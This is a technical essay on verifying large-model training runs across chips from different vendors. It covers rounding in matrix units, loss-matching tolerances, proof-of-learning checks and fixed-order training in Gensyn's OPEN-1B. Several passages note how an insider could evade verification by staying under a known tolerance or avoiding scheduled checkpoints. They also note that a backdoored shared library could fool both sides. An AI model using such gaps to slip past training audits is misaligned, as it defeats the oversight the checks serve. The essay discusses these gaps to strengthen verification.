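Block sizes and internal widths change between chip generations. The table lists them for the common 16-bit format, based on Xie and colleagues, Khattak and Mikaitis, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026). The last column shows what these rules imply for one small dot product.

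| Chip | Products per block | Binary places kept ($F$) | When the running total is added | Final rounding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | with the products | truncation | 0 |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | with the products | truncation | 0 |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | with the products | truncation | 0.001953 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | with the products | to nearest | 0.002001 |
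| AMD MI250X | 4, in pairs | rounds to 32 bits at each addition | after the products | to nearest | 0 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | after the products | to nearest | 0 |

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001). The two large products cancel, so the exact answer is about 0.002. Because the largest exponent is 15, an A100 keeps only multiples of $2^{-9}$, or about 0.00195, and loses both small products, which are each about 0.001. An H100 keeps one more binary place, so its smallest unit is about 0.00098 and both small products survive, though truncated.

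Badash and colleagues report a result of 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, and attribute the difference to the chips' tensor cores. That is hard to reconcile with their own finding that the L40S's generation has the same structure as the A100's. Khattak and Mikaitis also found the two chips identical for 16-bit inputs, so both should return 0. More likely, the software used different kernels on the two chips. If a kernel gives the first and third products to one thread and the second and fourth to another, it computes (65504 − 65504) + (0.001 + 0.001), which is 0.0020 on either chip.

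AMD has changed its design more radically than NVIDIA. The MI100 adds a block exactly and rounds once. Its successor, the MI250X, adds products in pairs and rounds every time. The MI300X aligns and truncates the products much as NVIDIA's chips do, but adds the running total afterwards, and if it has to shorten that total it rounds down, towards minus infinity. Xie and colleagues show how far this can go with the sum

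$$2048 \times 2048 - 2048 \times 2048 - 0.000001,$$

where the last term is the running total. The MI300X keeps multiples of 0.25 at this scale, so it rounds −0.000001 down to −0.25. NVIDIA's tensor cores truncate it to 0. By the same paper's rules for the MI250X, the two products would cancel first and −0.000001 would come through unharmed.

Errors that large occur only when the products are big and the running total is small and negative. Rounding down can also cause a subtler bias. When Xie and colleagues simulated the MI300X on random matrices with large entries, its errors skewed negative, whereas truncation gave errors evenly spread around zero. Such a bias would not average out over many additions.

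Chips also differ in how they add products of 8-bit numbers. The H100's dedicated instructions keep only 13 binary places, while the B200's keep 25. The MI300X keeps 24 but adds odd- and even-numbered products separately before combining the two sums. Xie and colleagues report that DeepSeek's engineers blamed the low precision of these sums on the H100's generation of chips for a loss of training accuracy, and did part of the addition on the chip's ordinary cores instead. A verifier would have to reproduce that workaround as well as the chip's arithmetic. Khattak and Mikaitis also found that one type of instruction on the H100 converts 8-bit inputs to 16 bits and uses the 16-bit circuits, so two kernels on the same chip can use different arithmetic.

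Even the 8-bit inputs may differ between vendors' chips. The MI300X and NVIDIA's chips use different versions of E4M3, a common 8-bit format. The largest value is 240 in the MI300X's version and 448 in NVIDIA's, and the same eight bits usually represent different numbers in each.

Less is public about TPUs. *Mass Matrix Assembly on Tensor Cores for Implicit Particle-In-Cell Methods* (2026) lists them among the engines that perform the same basic multiply-and-add step with different tile shapes and number formats. But Xie and colleagues, Badash and colleagues, and the Khattak papers tested only GPUs. A state that wanted to replay a TPU run on GPUs would first have to do similar tests on TPUs or persuade Google to disclose their rounding rules.

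### Exponentials, fused steps and tiny numbers

Attention uses exponentials, and normalisation layers divide by square roots. IEEE 754 requires correctly rounded results for basic arithmetic, but not for exponentials, sines and similar functions. Cankaya found that NVIDIA's fast circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots use lookup tables that depend on the chip's architecture, and that their results can be off by up to two units in the last binary place. Software computes other functions, such as the sines and cosines that encode a token's position in the text, and their results depend on the mathematics library and sometimes on its version.

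*Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) describes a test program whose final results were far apart on NVIDIA and AMD chips. The two vendors implement the remainder function fmod differently, which caused a tiny discrepancy that grew with every pass through a loop. Training rarely involves remainders, but it also feeds the result of each step into the next.

Fused multiply-add is a single instruction that computes $a \times b + c$ and rounds once. Separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives

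$$\text{separate: } 1.02 - 1.02 = 0 \qquad \text{fused: } 1.0201 - 1.02 = 0.0001$$

The compiler, rather than the programmer, often determines whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it are fused into one operation. The optimizer multiplies and then adds whenever it updates its running averages, so a different compiler could change the last bits of the optimizer state even if both clusters started the step with identical gradients.

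Chips also differ in how they treat subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the format stores them with fewer significant bits. In FP16, the common 16-bit format, these are numbers smaller in magnitude than about 0.00006, and gradients are often that small. The MI250X's matrix cores replace them with zero. Xie and colleagues cite a warning by PyTorch's developers that training in FP16 may then fail to converge. The developers' remedy was to convert the numbers for the backward pass to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range but only eight significant bits instead of eleven. AMD's next generation keeps subnormals, but it still treats any product of $2^{128}$ or more as infinite, whereas NVIDIA's tensor cores let such products cancel within a block.

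Two vendors' libraries may use different random-number generators, in which case the same seed gives different dropout masks. Rounding is a smaller problem, because the generators mostly work with integers. But generators of normally distributed numbers typically also use logarithms and cosines, which the libraries may approximate differently.

Atomic additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, can make identical runs give different results even on a single chip. Cankaya explains that the order depends on which threads are waiting for memory, the clock speed and the chip's temperature. In Cankaya's tests of trained models, atomic additions were the only source of variation between identical runs, and they occurred only in certain kernels for models with compressed integer weights.

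Training is especially prone to rounding differences because FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, uses atomic additions in its backward pass, and their order can vary between runs. According to Thinking Machines, a common alternative written in Triton avoids atomic additions by recomputing some values, which requires 40% more arithmetic.

Cankaya ranked these causes roughly by how much they changed a trained model's outputs. The number format and precision mattered most, followed by the choice of attention kernel and then the GPU model. Batch size and the degree of tensor parallelism were among the factors that mattered least. The ranking covers only inference on NVIDIA chips, so differences between vendors or in the backward pass could be larger.

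### What the 4-bit standard leaves open

Chips that follow the same standard can still round differently. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, has published a standard for number formats that use few bits, the MX formats, and recent chips from both NVIDIA and AMD support its 4-bit version, MXFP4. Each number takes one of 15 values from −6 to 6, and every block of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. The standard defines what each pattern of bits means and what the dot product of two blocks equals in exact arithmetic. But it lets the chip's designers choose the precision of the running total, the rounding and the order of addition, as Rhyner and colleagues point out.

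Suppose three pairs of blocks contribute $2^{30}$, 1 and $-2^{30}$ to a sum, added from left to right. A chip that keeps its running total in 32-bit floating point returns 0, because $2^{30} + 1$ needs 31 significant bits and the total has room for 24, so the 1 is lost. A chip with a wide enough total returns 1. Both chips comply with the standard.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips add the products exactly in groups of 16, apply the scales, and then align up to four group sums with the running total, keeping 35 binary places. The standard does not require AMD to do the same. Khattak and colleagues could not test AMD's newest architecture, CDNA 4, because they had no access to it.

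Small differences may also matter more at 4 bits. When Rhyner and colleagues compared two and four GPUs, 18 times as many predictions changed in MXFP4 as in bfloat16. A likely reason is that neighbouring 4-bit values are so far apart. If a number lies close to the boundary between two of them, a difference in its last digit can change which one it rounds to, and the next layer receives a quite different input.

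### The same order with different bits

A verifier with the same type of chip could replay the original run from a record of how all the work was split and the order of every addition. Following that record on another vendor's chips could still give different bits, starting at the first block where the two chips' matrix units round differently. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software control cannot make even small matrix products reproducible across devices.

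Both vendors' matrix units can still return the same answer, whatever order they add in, if every product and partial sum fits into the accumulator without rounding. Some systems try to guarantee this for the whole run. Software can also bypass the matrix units and imitate another chip's rounding with ordinary instructions. For 64-bit numbers, recent matrix units from both vendors follow the standard's fused multiply-add, one product after another, but 64-bit arithmetic is far too slow for training a large model. For the 8- and 16-bit formats that developers actually use, the partners would have to agree on both the order of addition and how to round, or avoid rounding inside the sums altogether.

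## The view that a close match is enough

The partners could also stop requiring identical bits. Companies already train models on one vendor's chips and then on another's without expecting the weights to agree exactly. Engineers compare the loss curves and test scores, and treat the runs as equivalent if these are close. A partner state could judge a replay the same way and accept any result within a tolerance. The original cluster could then train as it does now, with its fastest kernels, its atomic additions and whatever order of addition its libraries use, as long as it logged its data and settings and kept its checkpoints.

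### What companies accept as the same run

The largest comparison comes from Meta. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trains tens of models on both NVIDIA and AMD chips, and that the training losses stay within 0.3% of each other at a scale of several thousand GPUs. The models' normalised entropy agrees to about $10^{-4}$. This measure compares the error of a model's click predictions with the error of always predicting the average click rate. Meta's engineers typically need months to improve it by 0.1% in a mature model, so the gap between vendors is roughly a tenth of a change they would care about.

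That is a good match for a company choosing its suppliers, but Meta reports it in one sentence of a paper about speed and shows no curves. The paper mostly concerns recommendation models, and 99% of Meta's production jobs for those models use 128 GPUs or fewer. The figure for thousands of GPUs therefore presumably comes from a few unusually large runs.

Ant Group's comparison is closer to what a joint project would need, because it involves a language model with 103 billion parameters. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the company's Ling 2.0 models, compares the loss on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs with the loss on another, unnamed kind of GPU. The difference fluctuated around zero throughout, with a mean within one-thousandth of zero. Positive and negative differences largely cancel in an average, so the gap at a single step may well have been larger. The engineers also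 started the comparison without loading the saved optimizer state, which a verifier would need to load.

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory use an explicit pass mark. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on an NVIDIA A100 system and on chips of four other designs. A chip passes if

$$\frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\frac{|L'_i - L_i|}{L_i} < 0.015,$$

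where $L_i$ is the A100s' loss at step $i$ and $L'_i$ is the other chip's. The average gap, in other words, has to stay below 1.5%. Here the differences cannot cancel, because the formula takes their absolute values. Three chips scored between 0.39% and 0.58%, and the fourth passed with 1.2%.

A single run can also use chips from two vendors. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps each on eight NVIDIA H200s and eight AMD MI325Xs together. They report that the loss curves closely overlap those from each vendor's chips alone, but give no figure for the gap. AMD chips computed some layers and NVIDIA chips the rest, so the two groups only had to pass results along a pipeline. The mixed run also had eight data-parallel replicas instead of four, so the curves overlapped even though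 both the layout and the chips changed.

Other teams compare the finished models. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained two models with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, one on a machine from Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, and the other on NVIDIA A100s. Their scores on eight tests differed by less than 0.5% in relative terms. This is weak evidence, because both models scored no better than chance on several of the tests, and two models at chance level will score about the same even if their training went differently. *MindVL* (2025), which describes training on Huawei's Ascend chips, reports final test scores within 1.5 points of those from a training framework for NVIDIA hardware.

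### What a matching loss can hide

Some deliberate changes to a training run shift the loss by less than 0.3%. When Ant Group trained its trillion-parameter model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit multiplications, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit run over 900 billion tokens. If a verifier accepted any loss gap up to 0.3%, the host of a joint project might switch most of the model to a different number format without failing the check.

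Comparing losses catches many serious mistakes. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a China Telecom and Huawei project in which the losses on two hardware platforms drifted far apart before the main run began. The losses matched at the first step, so the forward pass was correct, but the backward pass did not match. By comparing intermediate numbers on both platforms, the engineers found that one framework was inconsistent in applying weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier report on Ant Group's models, describes a similar problem. The engineers had checked the basic operations one by one, but the losses still diverged until the engineers aligned the whole forward and backward passes. A partner state should therefore expect honest replays to fail at first for ordinary software reasons,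 and ideally fix these problems before the joint run starts.

Other faults leave the loss looking healthy. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon's engineers built to find such faults. Tests on three training frameworks and five newly released models found 61 problems, 32 of which caused no error message and no visible trouble in training. At least 16 of those 32 were in runs that had passed Amazon's whole-run checks. In one case, the software loaded the weights of all 32 experts in each layer the wrong way round. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training and the run passed.

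Those whole-run checks only test whether training is stable. A verifier with the original loss curve would have noticed the loss of 17.08 at once. The verifier would probably have had more trouble noticing another fault, in which the software left the end-of-reply token out of the loss, so the model never learned when to stop.

### One step from a shared checkpoint

A stricter version of the same view requires replaying a single step or a short segment from a shared checkpoint and comparing the weights or gradients number by number. Small differences can grow from step to step, so a comparison over a whole run needs a wide tolerance, but the tolerance can be much narrower after one step. The comparison also covers every weight, whereas the loss is a single average over the batch.

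*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach, and Shavit's distance test comes from it. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and logs the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a signature of those examples. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the few saved intervals in which the weights moved furthest. It reruns the $k$ steps of each interval on its own machines and accepts the interval if the resulting weights are within a distance $\delta$ of the saved ones. Jia and colleagues wanted the test to work even when the verifier's hardware differs from the trainer's, and to require only extra logging from the trainer.

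The verifier must set $\delta$ before it starts, and the right value depends on the hardware, model, data, settings and $k$. One rule of thumb in the paper is to use the average size of a few updates. That seems generous, since it is about how far the weights move in a whole training step.

Jia and colleagues replay the intervals with the largest updates. They reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, while someone who forges a training record to save computation will leave large jumps in it. But an insider who slips a few documents into a real run has no reason to cause an unusually large update, so a partner state would do better to pick intervals at random or replay them all.

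Storage limits how short the intervals between checkpoints can be. A run of a million steps that saved a two-terabyte checkpoint every 100 steps would fill 20 petabytes. Engineers already save checkpoints to recover from crashes, but less often than a verifier might like. Ant Group's trillion-parameter run saved one every 48 minutes. For a one-step test, the host could occasionally save two checkpoints one step apart. This would need little extra storage but would leave all the other steps untested, and an insider who knew the schedule could avoid the tested ones.

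### A tolerance based on measured noise

Someone still has to decide how large an honest difference can be. The TeleChat engineers use a table based on experience, in which an operation's tolerance rises with the number of additions it contains. For 32-bit numbers, the tolerance goes from 0.0001 for fewer than 2,000 additions to 0.008 for 200,000. For 16-bit numbers, it goes from 0.004 to 0.2, so two results of a long sum can differ considerably and still count as a match.

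Plumbline measures the noise instead. Its step check runs one training step on the same examples in two ways: in the training framework under test, and in the code published with the model, which runs in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The second run serves as the reference and shares no kernels or parallelism layout with the first. To keep the check small, Amazon's engineers use only the first layers of the model, with their real weights. They sort the gradients into groups by component, such as attention or the experts, and compute for each group

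$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2},$$

where $g$ is the framework's gradient and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference gradient. Suppose that a group had only two weights, with a reference gradient of (3, 4) and a framework gradient of (3.03, 4.04). The difference has length 0.05 and the reference has length 5, so $s$ is 0.01, an error of 1%.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on two noise floors. The run-to-run floor, $F_1$, is the value of $s$ between two runs of the same unchanged recipe, so it includes effects such as atomic additions. The precision floor, $F_2$, is the value of $s$ between a 16-bit and a 32-bit run of the reference code, and shows how much error the 16-bit format causes by itself. A group fails the check if

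$$s > 4\,\max(F_1, F_2).$$

If the two floors in the example were 0.2% and 0.3%, the limit would be 1.2% and the group would pass.

Wen and colleagues tested the factor of four with three models on three frameworks. In runs without known defects, the error of the unchanged recipe never exceeded 3.44 times the larger floor. In steps that had a known defect and failed the check, it was at least 4.35 times the floor. The limit lies between these figures, but the second excludes defects that passed the check, as one with an error of three times the floor would have. The calibration is therefore better evidence that sound steps pass than that faulty ones fail.

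Large faults do stand out. In one model, splitting the matrices across eight chips made the software sum an already complete gradient again, so some weights received eight times their proper gradient. For those weights alone, $s$ would be 7.

A verifier could adapt this check to compare its own gradient for the full model with the original cluster's. It would not need the host to save gradients separately. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps a running average $m$ of the gradients, which it updates as $m_{t+1} = \beta m_t + (1-\beta)g$. From two checkpoints one step apart, the verifier can therefore work out

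$$g = \frac{m_{t+1} - \beta m_t}{1-\beta},$$

apart from some rounding. It would also need a third noise floor, for the honest difference between the two vendors' chips, and would have to measure that on runs it trusts. If the host supplied the noise measurements, it could make its own tolerance wider.

### Software faults and insiders

A replay that passes a one-step test shows that the recorded data and settings lead to roughly the recorded result. The test would expose a host that had trained on a largely different batch, used the wrong learning rate or overwritten a large part of the weights. Advocates of a close match can fairly say that a partner state learns much more from this test than from the final weights alone, and that it doesn't slow the original run.

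The industry checks do not show that every change below the limit is harmless. Engineers designed them to find bugs, which are accidental, but an insider who learns the limit can choose a change that stays under it. Plumbline's pass mark is even fixed in advance for each version of the system, which makes sense when the aim is to judge every model alike.

*Proof-of-Learning* considers an adversary who wants credit for a model without doing the training. The insider in a joint project, by contrast, has the whole cluster and runs every step. The tolerance was a weakness even against the first kind of adversary. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes how a forger can exploit a loose tolerance by designing data to fit a false record.

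Faulty chips sometimes flip a bit without crashing. To catch these small errors, Meta replays training steps and compares checksums instead of relying on the loss. The checksums reveal any step that gives a different result when repeated. Meta then compares the GPUs in a server with one another and takes the server out of service if one GPU's result differs from all the rest. This kind of check requires working chips to return the same bits.

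## The view that the run should fix the order of every sum

Meta can require bit-identical results because it compares identical chips. A joint project could require the same of all its members' machines, whatever their make, if it fixed the order of every addition before training began. The original cluster and every verifier would run software that follows this order, and a replay would have to match bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes reproducing large models exactly as a tractable engineering problem, in which the open question is how much of the process to make deterministic and at what cost.

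Most of the slowdown falls on the original cluster, because it has to train with the slower software. The partners also have to agree on the order before the run starts, since nobody can change the order of additions that have already happened.

### A fixed order on one chip

Gensyn, the company that trained OPEN-1B, puts this idea into practice with a library called RepOps. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, described an early version as part of a scheme for settling disputes between computing providers. Their matrix multiplication lets the GPU work on as many entries of the output as it likes at once, but computes each entry strictly from the first product to the last:

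$$s_k = \text{round}\big(s_{k-1} + \text{round}(a_k b_k)\big), \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

A product with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has about a million entries, enough to keep a GPU busy without splitting any sum. Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of about 200% over NVIDIA's own software for matrices of size 256, which leave much of the chip idle, and 35% to 70% for large ones, depending on the GPU. Training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and nearly five times as long on a T4, a GPU with much less memory.

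This version handled only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time. Arun and colleagues tested it on four NVIDIA GPU models and left training across several GPUs to future work.

Exponentials and similar functions need separate treatment because each vendor approximates them differently. RepOps replaces the vendors' versions with its own, which perform the same basic steps in the same order everywhere. Microsoft's *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) uses a stricter rule. It combines a controlled order with correct rounding, which means that an operation must return the representable number closest to the exact answer. With a rule for ties, only one number qualifies, so any two chips that follow these rules return the same result. Arun and colleagues believe that RepDL was the first open-source library to make machine-learning operations reproducible by controlling their order. Its code page describes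 it as a research project for non-production use, and Rhyner and colleagues list no reported overhead for it.

### When the batch or the cluster changes

RepOps deals with different chips. Other engineers have worked on the narrower problem of keeping the order of each sum fixed when the same kind of chip receives a different share of the work.

Thinking Machines wrote kernels that are batch-invariant, meaning that the result for one example doesn't depend on how many others the GPU processes with it. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way to do this is to use one kernel configuration for all sizes, even where another would be faster. Attention is harder, because its sums over keys can be so long that several processors have to share them. Ordinary software splits the keys evenly into as many pieces as it needs, so 1,000 keys might become four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines instead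 fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the same keys always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

To test the kernels, Thinking Machines sent the same question 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, with random sampling turned off. The ordinary software produced 80 different answers, while the new kernels produced the same answer every time. The new kernels made matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and generating 1,000 answers with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

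A verifier with a small cluster could use such kernels to reproduce the original predictions with smaller micro-batches. The weight gradients would still differ, because smaller micro-batches change how their terms are grouped when summed. Thinking Machines left out the sums that span several GPUs, and doesn't claim that its kernels give the same bits on another GPU model.

Zhang and colleagues, who analysed how tensor parallelism cuts matrix multiplications, designed kernels that keep the order when the number of GPUs changes. Suppose that a long sum consists of eight blocks of products, $p_1$ to $p_8$. The kernels always add them as a binary tree:

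$$\big((p_1 + p_2) + (p_3 + p_4)\big) + \big((p_5 + p_6) + (p_7 + p_8)\big)$$

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can each compute one of the large brackets and then add the results, and four can each start with one pair. The additions are the same in every case, and only their location changes. Ordinary kernels break this pattern because they add a GPU's own blocks from left to right, so the first of two GPUs would compute $((p_1 + p_2) + p_3) + p_4$. Zhang and colleagues also had to write their own all-reduce, because NCCL's trees become chains inside a server.

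Zhang and colleagues ran each test problem under twelve combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. With ordinary software, an 8-billion-parameter model gave twelve different outputs per problem on one set of maths questions. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to about eight, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to one. Using both sets of kernels made the model 22% to 63% slower. The number of GPUs has to be a power of two. The kernels cover only the forward pass, and the backward pass splits different sums. On a second type of NVIDIA GPU, the outputs again matched each other, but Zhang and colleagues don't report whether they matched those from the first type.

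### Training for replay

OPEN-1B, which Gensyn released in September 2026, covers far more of the training process. It is a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Training took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100s in six servers. Donaghy and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to replay a step on a single ordinary machine.

They began with the data. Random generators decide which source supplies the next document and in what order each source's files and documents appear. Their seeds depend only on the run's own settings, such as its main seed and the names of the sources. The software joins the documents into one long stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 predictions. With $R$ GPUs, GPU number $r$ takes every window $m$ for which

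$$m \bmod R = r.$$

Adding GPUs therefore changes which GPU loads a window but not what the window contains. A small record of the position in the stream is enough to restart the stream on any cluster.

RepOps applies a similar principle to random numbers on the chips, computing the number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$. An ordinary generator keeps an internal state that changes with every draw, so the number each operation gets depends on the order of the draws. OPEN-1B's training was an easy test of this, because the model uses no dropout and needs random numbers mainly for its initial weights.

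Where chips behave differently, RepOps makes them all match the least capable one. Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, so RepOps makes NVIDIA GPUs and CPUs do the same. It also forbids fused multiply-add. To take an average, a CPU divides and rounds correctly, while the standard software on NVIDIA GPUs multiplies by a reciprocal, so the last bit can differ unless the divisor is a power of two. RepOps multiplies by the same precomputed reciprocal on every machine.

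These rules work only if the designers know all the machines in advance. If a partner later wanted to verify the run on a chip with a limitation that the original training had not allowed for, the partner would have to imitate the missing behaviour in software, which would probably be considerably slower.

OPEN-1B uses integer arithmetic for most of its matrix multiplications, so the order of those sums does not affect the result. It converts weights and activations to 8-bit integers, and the matrix units add the products in 32-bit integers. Integer addition does not round as long as the total fits, so these sums come out the same in any order and on any vendor's correctly working hardware. In the backward pass of attention, where ordinary kernels use atomic additions, OPEN-1B adds the query gradients in a 64-bit fixed-point format, which also gives the same result in any order. The prescribed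 order matters for the remaining floating-point sums, including those in normalisation, the loss, the output layer and the gradients that the GPUs combine.

### Replaying 48 GPUs on one

Each of the six servers held one replica of the model, divided among its eight GPUs. In the main part of the run, every GPU processed six micro-batches per step, so a step contained 288 micro-batches, or about 4.7 million tokens.

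The audit program computes the gradients of all 48 GPUs one after another and adds them at three levels, in the order the cluster used.

At the lowest level, it takes GPU number $r$ and adds the gradients of that GPU's six micro-batches, each multiplied by one sixth:

$$g_r = \big(\big(\tfrac{1}{6}g_{r,1} + \tfrac{1}{6}g_{r,2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{6}g_{r,3}\big) + \dots + \tfrac{1}{6}g_{r,6}$$

The next level combines the eight GPUs in a server, numbered 0 to 7, again from left to right. For the first server, this gives

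$$s_0 = \tfrac{1}{8}\Big(\big((g_0 + g_1) + g_2\big) + \dots + g_7\Big).$$

The cluster does this in parallel. The GPUs first send one another the pieces they need, which involves no arithmetic. Each GPU then sums, in ascending order, the eight contributions to its own slice of the gradient. The audit program needs only one running total, because it finishes with each GPU before starting on the next.

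The top level combines the six servers' results, $s_0$ to $s_5$, which the cluster does by recursive doubling. The audit program reproduces the pairing with a method that resembles counting in binary. Whenever it holds two blocks that cover the same number of servers, it adds them into one block of twice the size:

1. It stores $s_0$. When $s_1$ arrives, it adds them and has a block of two.
2. It stores $s_2$. When $s_3$ arrives, it adds those two, which gives a second block of two, and immediately adds the two blocks into a block of four.
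3. It stores $s_4$. When $s_5$ arrives, it adds them and has a block of two beside the block of four.
4. No servers are left, so it adds the two blocks, although their sizes differ.

The result, which the program then multiplies by one sixth, is

$$\big((s_0 + s_1) + (s_2 + s_3)\big) + (s_4 + s_5).$$

The pairing affects the total. Suppose again that a chip keeps three significant digits, and that the six servers contribute 1.00, 0.004, 0.004, −1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 to one weight. The first pair gives 1.00 and the second gives −0.996, so the block of four sums to 0.004. The last pair adds 0.008, and the total is 0.012. Adding from left to right would give 0.008. The exact answer is 0.016, so an auditor who computed it would fail to match an honest run.

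The program never has to hold more than three of these server-level sums at once, and it can move any it doesn't need yet to disk. When the gradient is complete, the program applies the optimizer, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the one Gensyn published for that step.

Prescribing an order in enough detail is harder than it looks. The paper's description and its pseudocode disagree about which leftover block comes first when the number of servers is not a power of two. With six servers there are only two blocks left, so it makes no difference. With seven there would be three, and the two readings would group them differently:

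$$\big(B_4 + B_2\big) + B_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad B_4 + \big(B_2 + B_1\big),$$

where $B_4$, $B_2$ and $B_1$ are the blocks of four, two and one. A state that wrote its own audit program from the paper alone could therefore get the wrong bits.

The published algorithm also depends on the original layout, even though the data stream does not. With two GPUs in one server, it would add four micro-batches, numbered from 0, as (0 + 2) + (1 + 3). With four GPUs, it would add them as ((0 + 1) + 2) + 3. A verifier with any number of chips can replay the run, but it has to know that the original used 48 GPUs in six servers and reproduce their grouping. A project that changed the size of its cluster partway through would have to record when.

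In Gensyn's single-server test, eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens a second. At that rate, one H100 with enough memory would need about 15 minutes for a step in the main part of the run. Gensyn published a hash for every step but a checkpoint only for every hundredth, so an auditor checking a step between checkpoints would first have to replay the steps since the last one. Replaying from one checkpoint to the next would take about a day. Replaying the whole run would take more than two years, which is why Donaghy and colleagues want to share the work among many auditors.

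### The price of the order

To measure the overhead, Donaghy and colleagues also ran the same architecture in ordinary 16-bit PyTorch, with the usual optimisations. Neither version computed hashes in this comparison. The last column compares the fixed-order all-reduce used between servers with NCCL's standard all-reduce.

| Servers (8 H100s each) | PyTorch, tokens per second | OPEN-1B, tokens per second | PyTorch faster by | Fixed-order all-reduce takes |
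|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times | – |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times | 1.13 times as long |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times | 1.59 times as long |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times | 3.54 times as long |

On six servers, OPEN-1B used about 5% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, compared with 27% for PyTorch. The gap narrows as servers are added, mainly because PyTorch gets less efficient. The servers had a slow network, and a faster program spends a larger share of its time waiting for the network. On a large cluster with a good network, the slowdown could well stay closer to the single-server figure.

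Hashing took another six seconds of each step, which typically lasted 28 seconds. With hashing included, the run was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. At PyTorch's speed, the same servers could have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days instead of four weeks. Gensyn computed the hashes on the servers' CPUs and expects to eliminate most of the hashing time by using the GPUs instead.

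The all-reduce accounts for a smaller part of the overhead so far. In a ring, each server passes on only a fraction of the gradient at a time, so NCCL's time hardly grew between four and six servers. In recursive doubling, every server sends its whole gradient in every round. Six servers also need extra rounds, because the last two do not fit the pairing of the first four. A project could avoid those extra rounds by using a power-of-two number of servers, though the number of ordinary rounds would still grow with the cluster.

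Accuracy also suffered, though only indirectly. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower. Fixing the order should not itself make a model worse, since one order of addition is roughly as good as another. Most of the gap probably comes from the 8-bit integers, which Donaghy and colleagues chose because the 16-bit version of RepOps was 12 times slower than PyTorch on one server.

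The integers also made training less stable. In an early run, the scale factors that convert weights to integers drifted until the gradients in the first layers exploded, and the engineers had to recompute the factors from the weights at every step. The standard remedy is to round up or down at random, which would have required position-based random numbers inside the optimizer. A frontier project would have to check every technique in its recipe against the rules, and some of its engineers would no doubt object.

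### Evidence so far

Engineering problems split the run that Donaghy and colleagues report into seven segments. Each restart went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, and the hashes of the repeated steps confirmed the restarts. This is good evidence that the run was deterministic, but Gensyn did the checking itself, on the cluster that had trained the model, and every phase of the run used 48 GPUs.

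Rhyner and colleagues, who compared OPEN-1B with other systems in November 2026, note that nobody had reported a replay on a different number of devices. No outside audit appears to have been published either. The design may well work as described, and Gensyn has released the data, checkpoints and audit program needed to test it. A partner state would still want someone other than Gensyn to replay at least a few steps before it built a joint project on this method.

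That state might also have chips that the audit program does not support. The program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, x86 and ARM processors, and Apple's chips, but not on AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs. RepOps is proprietary, so a state could not simply add support for its own hardware. Using one company's library on both the original cluster and the verifier is also a security risk, because a fault or backdoor in the library could produce the same wrong bits on both sides. The partners would need the source code, or a specification precise enough for each of them to write its own version.

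OPEN-1B's cluster was also simple by frontier standards. It used data parallelism and sharding, whereas larger models also need tensor, context or expert parallelism, each of which splits more sums across chips. The tree-based kernels may offer a way to handle tensor parallelism, but somebody would have to extend them to the backward pass and combine them with the rest of the training setup.

A fixed order is hard to keep on some of the fastest hardware. When network switches add up the gradients, the order depends on which server runs which part of the job, and this can change every time the job starts. *In-Network Collective Operations* (2026) calls keeping the same summation tree from one job to the next an open research problem. A joint project could do without such switches, as OPEN-1B did, but it would lose some speed.

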